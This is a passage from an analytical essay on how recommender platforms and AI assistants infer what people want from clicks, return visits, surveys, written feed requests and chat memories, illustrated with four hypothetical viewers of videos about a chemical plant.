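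When sessions grow longer but fewer people open the app, the platform may be encouraging impulsive use that leaves the remaining users worse off. The platform could also insert breaks, which give people a chance to reconsider and leave. Breaks should make little difference to people who still want to watch, so if many people leave at the first break, this suggests they were watching on impulse. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so if it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, gossip is probably the more tempting of the two.

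Each of these inferences depends on an assumption about what a break or autoplay does to people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can't come from the data. Ben, for example, might leave at a break because it gave him time to look out of the window and see that all was well. The model is also purely theoretical and leaves out habit, so its viewer is as susceptible on the hundredth evening as on the first.

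### What it means when people come back

If the length of a session can't separate impulse from benefit, perhaps the time between sessions can. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that a worthwhile session makes people more likely to return for a long time, while one that only gratified an impulse has a brief effect. They model the rate at which someone opens the app as

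rate = *μ* + the sum, over past visits, of [*a*₁*β*₁exp(−*β*₁*d*) + *a*₂*β*₂exp(−*β*₂*d*)]

Here *μ* is the rate at which the person would visit regardless of past visits, and *d* is the time since a given visit. *a*₁ measures how strongly the videos in that visit gratified the person's impulses, and *a*₂ measures how much they benefited the person. *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how quickly the impulsive and beneficial effects fade, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that the impulsive effect fades faster. With *β*₁ = 4 and *β*₂ = 1, as in most of their simulations, only 2 percent of the impulsive effect remains after one unit of time, compared with 37 percent of the beneficial one.

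The algorithm searches for the values that make the recorded visits most likely. Given the features of each video, it uses the visits to estimate two sets of tastes for each person, one for what tempts them and one for what benefits them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will identify both sets, provided that the two effects fade at different speeds, the person has seen a wide variety of videos, and the choice of videos does not depend on when the person visited before. A platform using the method would struggle to meet the last condition, because it would choose new videos based on earlier visits.

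All the tests used simulated people. Recommending whatever the algorithm judged most beneficial gave them the greatest possible benefit. Ranking by temptation and benefit combined, which stood in for ordinary engagement, gave them little more than half as much once their tastes for the two conflicted even slightly. But the algorithm needed a huge amount of data. In one experiment it learned from about a million visits by a single simulated person, and someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce as many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of people who behave alike, which would provide more data but would group Ben with Dev.

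Ben also returns for a reason that the model doesn't include. If he checks every evening regardless of what he saw the night before, the algorithm will attribute his visits to *μ* and learn nothing about his tastes. But if a video about corroded valves frightens him so much that he comes back every night for a month, the algorithm will infer from this slowly fading effect that the video did him a lot of good, and will recommend others like it. A video proving that the company had emptied the tanks would be far better for him, but he might never return after watching it, and the algorithm would rate it as nearly worthless. It would also undervalue the explanation that finally satisfied Ana.

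Agarwal and colleagues concede that people may keep returning even when a platform isn't meeting their long-term goals, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model. They cite evidence that benefit and lasting use go together on average, and expect return visits to indicate benefit correctly more often than clicks or watch time do. That seems plausible for entertainment, since people eventually drop a service that bores them. It is least plausible when people come back because of a problem that the videos don't solve. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against treating visits as the goal, since a platform that tried only to maximize its daily visitors might do so by offering something tempting every day.

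### Fast choices and slow ones on Facebook

Choosing quickly can also lead people to act against their considered preferences. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Automating Automaticity* through favoritism toward one's own group. Snap decisions tend to show more of it than careful ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should show more of it too.

The researchers first ran an experiment in which 981 Americans chose four movies from a list. Each movie came with a stranger's recommendation, under a randomly assigned name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and heard that this was plenty. Others had five minutes, heard that this wasn't much, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared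 with 3.1 points for hurried participants. An algorithm trained on the unhurried choices ranked recommendations from a person's own group about one place higher than others, while one trained on the hurried choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the idea less well. Participants showed no statistically clear favoritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller for the hurried group. The algorithm trained on hurried choices nevertheless showed more favoritism than the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which can expose a pattern too faint to detect in the choices. That is possible, but it makes the second experiment weak evidence that haste caused the pattern.

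They then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, users reported giving decisions about friend suggestions more thought than decisions about posts. For the audit, American participants shared their screens while an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds and the apparent race of each poster. Participants also rated how much they wanted to see each post. The News Feed sample had 662 people, 436 of whom then did a similar exercise with friend suggestions. A smaller audit in India, with 200 participants, compared Hindus and Muslims.

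| How much higher the algorithm ranked people from the user's own group | News Feed | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 places | No detectable difference; probably less than 0.19 |
| India, by religion | 1.11 places | About 0.2 places; possibly as much as 0.84 |

The News Feed figures compare posts that participants said they wanted to see to the same degree. In the United States, posts from the user's own group in the least-wanted quarter ranked higher than other posts in the next quarter up, yet participants' ratings favored neither group. Participants probably weren't hiding a preference, because they didn't know that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 people asked about its purpose guessed it.

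The contrast between the two algorithms is harder to interpret. Participants rated friend suggestions by how familiar the person was, not by how much they wanted to add them, so the two comparisons don't hold the same thing constant. The algorithms also differ in other ways, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of quick decisions or see how Facebook's software works. The audit is good evidence that News Feed departs from what people say they want, but only suggestive evidence that quick decisions are the reason.

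Agan and colleagues propose two corrections. A platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of content get more clicks than those answers would justify, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. Or it could compare a quick behavior, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment. If a kind of content scores much higher on the quick measure, automatic reactions are probably inflating its score. *The Inversion Problem* cautions that even the slowest recorded behavior may be partly automatic, so the platform would need a psychological model to estimate what users would choose after full deliberation.

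Chloe is a problem for the second correction. She writes her rebuttals slowly and checks every figure, so a platform that gave extra weight to comments because they take thought would count her objections more heavily than before. Her slowness is evidence that she meant to reply, but not that she approved of the video.

### Whether there is a reflective self to uncover

All these proposals assume that people hold considered preferences that impulse or haste conceals. Economists who study psychological influences on choice often assume the same. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the attempt to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. They argue that this approach pictures a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell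 distorts choices, but the economists take the inner agent's rationality for granted and offer no psychology of it. Sugden's *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* argues that the inner agent would need some valid form of reasoning that produces the same preferences in every context.

One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug, and then said what they would sell it for, valued it at $7.12. Nobody can give a good reason for the difference, but this doesn't show which figure is the mistake. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. These choices are inconsistent,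 but they don't show whether a worker really wants an apple or a Mars bar.

The same doubt applies to Dev. At eleven at night he wants another video, and at nine the next morning he wishes he had stopped after five. By then he is rested and no longer feels the pull of the videos, much as a worker who has just had lunch doesn't feel next week's hunger, so his morning view isn't necessarily wiser, although it sounds that way. Watson's cool moment, in which people consult their values calmly, is also just one context, and we need a further reason to give it authority. Asking Dev how satisfied he is with his life wouldn't settle the matter, since such judgments depend on what people are thinking about at the time.

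Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When several companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has almost certainly made a mistake. But those options can be ranked objectively by price, and there is no such ranking for a video and an hour of sleep.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden borrowed the term "preference purification" from Daniel Hausman, who replied to them in *On the Econ within* (2016). He separates three criticisms and questions each of them: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. In a rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante et al. acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

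The researchers who study algorithms make more modest claims than the critique might suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, and don't present this as a discovery. Agan and colleagues grant that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. *The Inversion Problem* argues that a partial correction can still be useful. People click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for this, even with a very incomplete picture of what a searcher had in mind. The argument is convincing for search, but that case resembles the electricity prices, because hardly anyone wants a result for its position on the page, whereas Dev does want the eleventh video when he clicks on it.

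A better reply may come from how Dev manages his own viewing. If he sets a limit of five videos and keeps it on both at night and in the morning, his preference for stopping is stable across contexts, unlike the mug valuations. If he turns the limit off every night and back on every morning, there may be no further fact about what he really wants. The platform could still make the limit easy to set and, if he asks, slow to remove, without deciding which of his preferences is the real one.

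### A considered look at something dreaded

Even if everyone had a stable reflective self, knowing its preferences about viewing wouldn't reveal why someone watches. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, Ben endorses his watching and would defend it the next morning. In the two-self model, his *p* is close to zero and his *v* is high, because a warning could be worth a great deal to him. Dev would have the same *p* and *v* on a night when he had nowhere to be in the morning.

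Like the value of information, *v* doesn't show whether someone is for or against what they watch. A platform that filtered out every impulsive view would therefore keep all ten views from each of Chloe, Ben and Ana, and could still treat all three as fans of the plant.

An anxious checker doesn't fit the model well either. The impulsive self keeps watching because the videos appeal to it, whereas someone replaying an all-clear for the sixth time may find it unappealing and wish to stop. A high *p* could still describe this person, since they keep going, but a break reminder that sends Dev to bed might only give them time for the doubt to return.

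The model's warning signs could also mislead the platform about Ben. He might stop opening the app because he trusted a leak alert, or because the feed had become too tempting. In both cases, the platform would see a heavy user quit overnight. If it judged the alert by the number of active users, it might withdraw the alert.

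## Asking people what they want to see

The platform could ask Ben whether he wants to keep his leak alert, instead of judging it by how much he watches. But no platform can ask everyone about everything, so platforms ask a few people about a few videos and use the answers to guess what everyone else would have said, as YouTube does with its star ratings.

### From a few answers to everyone's feed

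Facebook uses survey answers to help rank videos in Reels, its short-video feed. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company picks some viewing sessions at random each day and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta sorts the answers into satisfied and not satisfied, and trains a small model to predict which group an answer would fall into. The small model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of behavior, along with features of the person and the video. It can therefore estimate the probability of a satisfied answer for any person and any video, including the vast majority that nobody was asked about. Meta includes this probability in the ranking score, so videos with a high probability get a modest boost and videos with a low one move down.

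Meta reports that when its old rules marked a video as matching someone's interests, they were right 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. These are the company's own figures, and the changes in ratings come from the same survey that supplied the training data. They are good evidence that Meta can predict people's answers, but they don't show whether the survey asked the right question.

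A more basic problem is that the small model predicts answers largely from behavior, so it will predict the same answer for all four viewers, whose records are identical. If Ben happens to get the survey and gives the video a 1, his answer becomes one training example among thousands and barely changes what the model predicts for him.

The choice of question matters too. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and their colleagues at Meta compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries. They wanted to know which answers would help predict whether a person came back to watch videos the next day.

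| Question added to the behavioral data | Number of answers | Correct predictions of who came back |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |

Bakhshi and colleagues chose the question about returning and trained a model to predict the answers. A video with more than a 76 percent predicted chance of a favorable answer gets a fixed boost. A video below 38 percent loses points, and the lower its chance, the more it loses. In a 14-day test, the number of sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error almost as large. The gains were clearer in complaints. Reported content fell by 1.36 percent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 percent. They acknowledge that so short a test can't establish long-term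 benefits to users.

Ben would truthfully answer that he is very likely to return for more videos about the plant. Neither this answer nor his return visits would show whether the videos do him any good. Ana might choose the neutral answer, since she doesn't know whether the next video will tell her anything new. The researchers left neutral answers out of the training data because they made the model less accurate, so the model would learn nothing from her answer.

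### Calibrating behavior with one trusted signal

Some people tell a platform what they don't want without being asked. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used such complaints to work out how much every other behavior should count. They studied Twitter's notifications, which told people, for example, that someone they followed had liked a tweet. People could click on a notification, reply to the tweet or linger on it, or they could complain by pressing "See less often".

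The method treats whether a person values a notification as a yes-or-no fact that can't be observed directly. The researchers trusted one signal, pressing "See less often", which they called the anchor. They made the unusually explicit normative assumption that nobody who presses it values the notification.

As a made-up example, suppose Twitter sends 100,000 notifications and people value half of them. They press "See less often" on 2,000, and only on ones they don't value, so they complain about 4 percent of the 50,000 unwanted notifications. Suppose people also replied to 1,000 of the notifications and complained about 15 of those. If the 4 percent rate holds here too, 375 of the 1,000 were unwanted and 625 were valued. A reply would then imply about a 62 percent chance that the person valued the notification.

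The same calculation gives an impossible result for clicks. Suppose people clicked on 10,000 notifications and complained about 600 of them. If those 600 are 4 percent of the unwanted ones, then 15,000 of the 10,000 notifications were unwanted. The calculation fails because people often click to find out what a notification is about and only then decide that they want fewer, so they are more likely to complain about an unwanted notification if they have clicked on it.

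To correct for this, we need to know how often people click on notifications they don't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that people valued none of them. Suppose people clicked on 8 percent of the random ones. They would then click on 4,000 of the 50,000 unwanted notifications. The other 6,000 clicks were on notifications they valued, so there is a 60 percent chance that someone who clicked on a notification valued it. The 600 complaints came from the 4,000 unwanted clicks, so the complaint rate after a click is 15 percent rather than 4 percent. People have to click before they can reply, so the same rate applies to replies. The 15 complaints among the replies now imply only 100 unwanted notifications, and the chance that someone who replied valued the notification rises to 90 percent.

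The researchers fitted three versions of the model to three days of real data. The table shows the probability of value that each version inferred from a behavior.

| Behavior | Behaviors treated as unrelated | Some behaviors require others, such as a click before a reply | Clicking also affects complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
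| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingering for over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The zeros in the first version are negative probabilities that the researchers rounded up. In the second version, most behaviors made it less likely that people valued a notification, which is hard to believe. The results became sensible only once the model allowed for people clicking to gather information, because until then curiosity had looked like dissatisfaction.

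"Sensible" here means that the results matched what the researchers expected. They didn't compare the results with surveys or test what happened when Twitter used them for ranking, though they recommend both. The figures also depend on guesses, for example that people valued half of the notifications the algorithm chose. The method's main advantage over hand-picked weights is that these guesses are explicit, so others can dispute them.

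For the four viewers, the method's results depend on the anchor. Ben and Chloe would not press "See less often", just as they would not press "not interested", so the method would count both as valuing the videos. This is true only in the sense that neither wants fewer of them. The paper notes that people may reply in anger, yet its model treats a reply as strong evidence of value. Someone who replies angrily every evening and never presses the button would therefore be counted as valuing what they reply to.

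### Feeds that take written requests

In October 2025, Meta announced changes to Facebook Reels that included a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Because buttons and ratings allow only a few possible answers, Meta has also begun to accept requests in people's own words. In December, Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which lets users enter topics they want to see more or less of, according to Meta's *User Control*. In February 2026, Threads, Meta's network for short posts, introduced Dear Algo, starting in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Users write a post saying what they want to see, and their feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Other users can repost the request to apply it to their own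 feeds.

Written requests could distinguish the four viewers better than any rating. Ben could write, "Tell me if anything goes wrong at the plant, and otherwise leave it out." But he would have to renew the request every three days for as long as the plant stands, and his post would reveal his fear to other people, who could repost it.

One of Meta's examples is a person who wants to see less about a TV show they haven't caught up on. That person probably loves the show and is avoiding spoilers. A system that treated the request as a sign of dislike would still be hiding the show once they had caught up and were ready to talk about it. The three-day limit helps in this case, though it doesn't suit Ben well.

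We don't yet know how well these requests work. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta hasn't disclosed how much weight a request has against other signals, how the system handles conflicting requests or what happens when the three days end. A request may well keep affecting the feed indirectly after that. If people engage with a lot of the posts it brings up, they should "teach the main algo" to keep showing similar ones, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. Ben would read every post about a possible leak, so three days of warnings could leave him with a feed full of them.

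An academic experiment on another platform suggests that this risk is real. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video app. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo thinks this happened because the campaign exposed people to content the algorithm would not otherwise have tried on them, they liked it, and the algorithm updated its recommendations. The platform started this campaign without a request from users, but a written request also makes a system show people things it normally wouldn't, and the system learns from what they do next.

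We have better outside evidence on simpler controls. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, pressing "Not Interested" brought a subject back down to about its normal level. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of written requests.

### Building a feed for someone else

Most surveys ask about one video at a time, but people may also have views about the whole feed, such as how varied it should be. Kim and colleagues gave a group of Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. The participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, as rated by the company NewsGuard, but in the first feed they hadn't engaged with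 such posts any more than with posts from low-quality sources.

In a later interview, participants chose one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They described what a good feed for this person would be like, then built one from 15 posts, ranking some and discarding others. Finally, they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

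The participants' feeds differed from the engagement feed more than randomly ordered feeds did, and their top posts came from more trustworthy sources. Most participants also found their own feeds more satisfying. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned balance and accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. One participant was torn over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up hostility between the parties, which shows that two values a person endorses can conflict over a single post.

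Their feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did. This is more encouraging than the 2023 Twitter audit, in which a feed based on stated preferences mostly removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. But Kim and colleagues had deliberately included both sides in the 15 posts, and people may be more willing to choose opposing views for someone else than to read them themselves.

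Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable. A platform that looked only at their feeds would conclude that all four wanted controversy. Stated preferences can therefore mislead, just as clicks can, when people's beliefs are false or incomplete.

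The study can't show how common the gap between stated and revealed preferences is. It analyzed only 20 people and excluded those without a gap, because its purpose was to find out how people understand the gap. Only four of the 48 people who started the survey were excluded for this reason, but this is weak evidence that nearly everyone has a gap, because the threshold was low. A participant had a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that kind of content one coin or none. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so even a person with no preference could easily qualify.

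### What can go wrong with the answers

People may give answers that make them look good. If we ask Dev at nine in the morning how many plant videos he wants, he may say five because he believes it or because five sounds more respectable than ten. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by not labeling any posts as divisive or low-quality, and by having participants design a feed for someone else. That probably made it easier to be candid, but what Dev thinks a stranger ought to see is weak evidence of what he wants to see himself.

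An observation from inside the industry suggests that self-flattering answers aren't always the main problem with asking people what they want. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) writes that platforms have often been disappointed when they asked users directly, because users expressed fairly positive attitudes toward sensitive content, meaning material that could be offensive or harmful, such as nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics. People also often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time. If they were answering mainly to look respectable, we would expect them to express disapproval of at least some of this content.

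Cunningham is reporting his experience and doesn't give figures for these surveys, but the claim is plausible. It weakens the hope that asking people what they want will automatically clean up a feed. Some people sincerely want what a platform would rather not show. Others can't tell that a story is false and mistakenly call it "informative". Chloe might call a false video informative because it told her which claim to rebut next.

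He adds that platforms often try several wordings of a question and keep the one whose answers best match their own measures of bad content, which explains some awkward questions, such as whether a post is "good for the world". A company that picks its question this way can say it is following its users' wishes when it has largely chosen the answer in advance. He does describe one apparent success. Facebook asked people whether they would like to see more posts like the one shown, and this seems to have raised both the quality of content and the rate at which people came back.

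Survey feedback is also "extremely sparse", according to Meta, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to respondents who resembled nonrespondents in age, region, activity and time on the platform. But this can't correct for differences in motive. Suppose 1,000 people finish a video about the plant, half of them fans and half worried neighbors. If 4 percent of the fans answer a survey but only 1 percent of the neighbors do, because they have gone straight to the next video to look for news, the platform gets 20 answers from fans and five from neighbors. If the two groups are the same age and equally active, fans still make up 80 percent of the answers after the correction.

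Even if everyone answered a survey honestly, their answers wouldn't show why they want to see more. Dev, Ben and Chloe would all say yes to "Do you want to see more like this?", but Dev enjoys the videos, Ben is afraid to miss one, and Chloe has another rebuttal to write. Ana might say yes to a video on the cooling system and no to another tour. The platform would learn that three of the four want more, but not that an alert or a document would serve two of them better.

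### Not clicking on what one is curious about

People may change their behavior when they know a platform is watching. Suppose Ana notices a corporate music video, and seeing it would be worth 1 to her. But she expects a click to bring ten more like it, each replacing something worth 0.2 more to her. Clicking would gain her 1 and lose her 2, so she scrolls past. The platform wrongly concludes that she isn't interested. She was curious about this video but didn't want the click to count as a request for more.

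*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models users who sometimes skip a video they would like in order to get better recommendations later. In its example, a person skips a few comedies they would enjoy because these are unlike the rest of what they watch, and both the person and the platform end up better off. Strategic behavior can therefore improve a platform's recommendations, even though it makes each click or skip harder to interpret.

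Several small studies have found people who hesitate to watch or search for something because it could change their recommendations. In *OtherTube* (2022), participants saw YouTube recommendations meant for strangers, and four of 41 hesitated to watch for fear of changing their own. One didn't click on an interesting video about Netscape, an early web browser, partly because YouTube would then suggest more. A participant in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) who had no cat was wary of searching for cat food for a friend.

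To measure the effect, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). The songs came in random order whatever anyone did, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third group nothing about this. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. Nobody had told the second group to press the buttons less, and they apparently did so because they thought the presses counted for less.

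Half of the participants had also heard at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They used likes and dislikes 3.6 more times on average than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm, though they may just have tried harder because they stood to gain something. Either way, the same person would leave a different record depending on how they expected it to be used.

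When asked, about 47 percent of participants described trying to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied widely between runs. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like anyway to get more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so their feeds wouldn't fill up with them. Another used private browsing to "just check something but not mess up my preferences", a clear example of curiosity without endorsement.

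The experiment shows that beliefs about an algorithm change how people use likes, but it is weaker evidence about curiosity. It didn't test whether people avoided something they were curious about, and it found only suggestive evidence that participants changed how long they listened to particular songs to signal their tastes. A platform could easily test this directly by showing people an odd video, telling half of them that watching it won't affect their recommendations, and comparing how many in each group watch. The difference would show how much curiosity people normally hide.

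Some people also interact with content, or avoid it, to influence what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people, 32 of whom had done this. Of 20 who explained why they had avoided something, eight wanted to keep harmful material from spreading, including one who had ignored a sensational news story. Chloe might well stop opening dubious videos once she realizes that each view helps them spread, and the platform would then infer that she had lost interest in the subject. Other respondents had liked and shared a video to help a stranger raise money, which is evidence of their generosity but weak evidence of what they want to watch.

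Surveys have the same weakness. Once people learn that their answers affect their feeds, they start using the answers to control what they see. If Ben expects that rating a video 5 for "matches your interests" will bring him ten more like it, he may rate it 1 even though nothing interests him more. The platform would then learn what he wants it to do, which may be more useful than the true answer, but it would be wrong to treat his 1 as indifference.

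### Three questions for the four viewers

A better survey would ask viewers what they want next instead of asking about the last video. Here are three questions a platform could ask someone who has finished several videos on one subject, with the answers we would expect from each viewer.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you like next on this subject? | An explanation of something I don't understand | News, but only if something changes | The sources behind a claim | More videos like these |
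| If we promised to tell you about any important change, would you still want these videos? | Yes, if they explain something new | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did you agree with what this video said? | Not sure | It depends on the video | No | Yes |

The first question separates all four without making anyone admit to being afraid or argumentative. But it takes longer to read than a row of stars, so fewer people would answer. If 2 percent of people answer a star rating and 1 percent answer this, the platform has to interrupt 100,000 people instead of 50,000 to get 1,000 answers. The question would also need an option for people who want nothing more, and people with mixed motives would need to be able to pick two answers. Acting on the answers would take the most work, because a platform that offers Ben news of changes has to find a reliable source for it, and a video app may only have more videos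 to give him.

The second question is quicker and picks out Ben. But he has to imagine an alert he has never used, and he may say yes because he doesn't trust the platform to send it. An anxious checker might sincerely say no but keep watching. The question could also worry people like Ana, who may not have considered that anything at the plant might change. And a platform paid by advertisers may be reluctant to ask a question that could lead it to show people less.

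The third question separates Chloe from Dev but helps little with the other two. It would be useful to a platform that can't tell objecting replies from approving ones. But it creates a record of what people believe, which is more sensitive than a record of what they watched, especially if the video is about politics or health. People might reasonably refuse to answer, and those with unpopular opinions would have the most reason to.

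For any of the three to help Ben, the platform would have to use his answer to adjust his own feed as well as to train a model. Otherwise, the model would go on predicting the same answer for all four viewers. The platform could ask once per subject instead of once per video, and ask again after a few months in case Ana has lost interest in the subject or Ben has moved house.

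## Questions put to AI assistants

Asking an AI assistant about something is not the same as wanting it, but a chat log can reveal a motive that a viewing log would omit. People tell an assistant what they want in their own words, unprompted by a survey. A question also takes more effort than a click and is about something specific.

Suppose the four viewers all ask an assistant, "How likely is a leak at the plant?" Ana wonders how the safety systems work, Ben is deciding whether to sleep at home, Chloe is checking a number from a video, and Dev has just argued with a friend who called the plant dangerous. The question doesn't reveal these different motives, and neither did the ten videos, but the viewers' next messages might.

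| | A message that suggests the motive | A message that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "I've always wondered how they'd stop one." | "What would cause it?" |
| Ben | "I live next door. Should I leave tonight?" | "How far would the gas spread?" |
| Chloe | "A video says 400 tons. Which report is that from?" | "How many tons does the plant store?" |
| Dev | "I love that place. Do they give tours?" | "Is it open to visitors?" |

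Any of the four might ask for the facts in the right-hand column. The messages in the middle column add something about the person, such as where they live, what they have to decide or how they feel. Strong words alone are a poor guide to what someone wants to happen, since a person who types "I'd love to know how far the gas would spread" is eager for an answer rather than a leak.

Some questions aren't sincere requests for an answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) explains that LMSYS, a widely studied collection of chats, comes from a site where people question language models to compare them. Someone who asks about chlorine there may only want to see which model answers better.

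Companies nevertheless infer preferences from chats when they store memories about users, choose ads and posts, and train their models.

### What assistants remember

A memory is a note that an AI assistant saves from one conversation to use in later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the accounts of ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories. Only 4 percent followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. About half of the memories contained psychological information, and 73 percent of those recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals.

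One participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." This is probably right, since people usually ask for bands similar to ones they like, but the participant could have been choosing music for a friend's party. When someone else asked what Schopenhauer meant by a sentence, the memory recorded that the user was "exploring" the concept, which doesn't imply approval. Similarly, "User asked whether the plant might leak" would be a safe memory about Ben, while "User is interested in chemical plants" could lead an assistant to show him more of what he fears.

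Dash and colleagues had a language model rate how well each person's history supported the memories. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. The 9 percent in the last two groups isn't the rate at which ChatGPT mistakes questions for wishes. Some memories seemed unsupported only because they came from uploaded files that the rating model couldn't see. Other memories may follow reasonably from what a person typed but be wrong about why they typed it.

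The study also describes 84 percent of the memories as directly grounded in what users wrote. That measure is based on the words a memory shares with the user's messages and earlier memories. "User likes chemical plants" would share two of its four words with a frightened question about chemical plants. The figure falls to 47 percent if we compare each memory only with the message that triggered it. Part of the difference comes from earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could make the next mistake look better supported.

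Nobody seems to have measured directly how often an assistant wrongly infers a preference from a question. A researcher could ask people soon after a chat why they asked each question and whether they would like to hear more about the subject, then compare their answers with the memories the assistant saved.

### Tests of what models infer

The closest benchmarks test whether models can work out lasting facts and preferences from a conversation. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Human annotators checked a list of what each conversation revealed about its user, and models then had to produce the list. The researchers scored the models' lists by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of a model's entries that were correct) with recall (the share of the correct entries it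 found).

The best model scored 0.67, but two human annotators scored only 0.76 against each other, because people also disagree about what a conversation reveals. Models, especially weaker ones, had more trouble finding information that users had only implied. GPT-4.1-mini found 55 percent of what users had stated directly but only 0.3 percent of what they had implied.

Software designed to manage memories found more of the correct entries but also produced many more wrong ones. EverMemOS, for example, found 93 percent of the correct entries, but only 5 percent of the entries it produced were correct. A platform that judged such a system by how much it recorded about Ben would miss that most of the entries were wrong.

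Another test comes close to the problem of motive. If a middle-aged professional once played a student in a story, an assistant helping with their resume should ignore the student's details. GPT-4.1-mini passed this kind of test 26 percent of the time, and none of the seven memory systems built on it passed more than 22 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84 percent, so the confusion is avoidable. Companies have released stronger models since. But none of the benchmark's tasks tests whether an assistant can tell if someone raised a subject because they liked it, feared it or were curious about it.

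*MemBubble* (2026) filters memories before treating them as preferences. It instructs a model to exclude passing moods and requests tied to a single task, such as translating a supplied text. This would sensibly keep one bad evening from being treated as a permanent trait, but it could also discard Ben's lasting need for warnings if he mentioned it only on a night when he was frightened.

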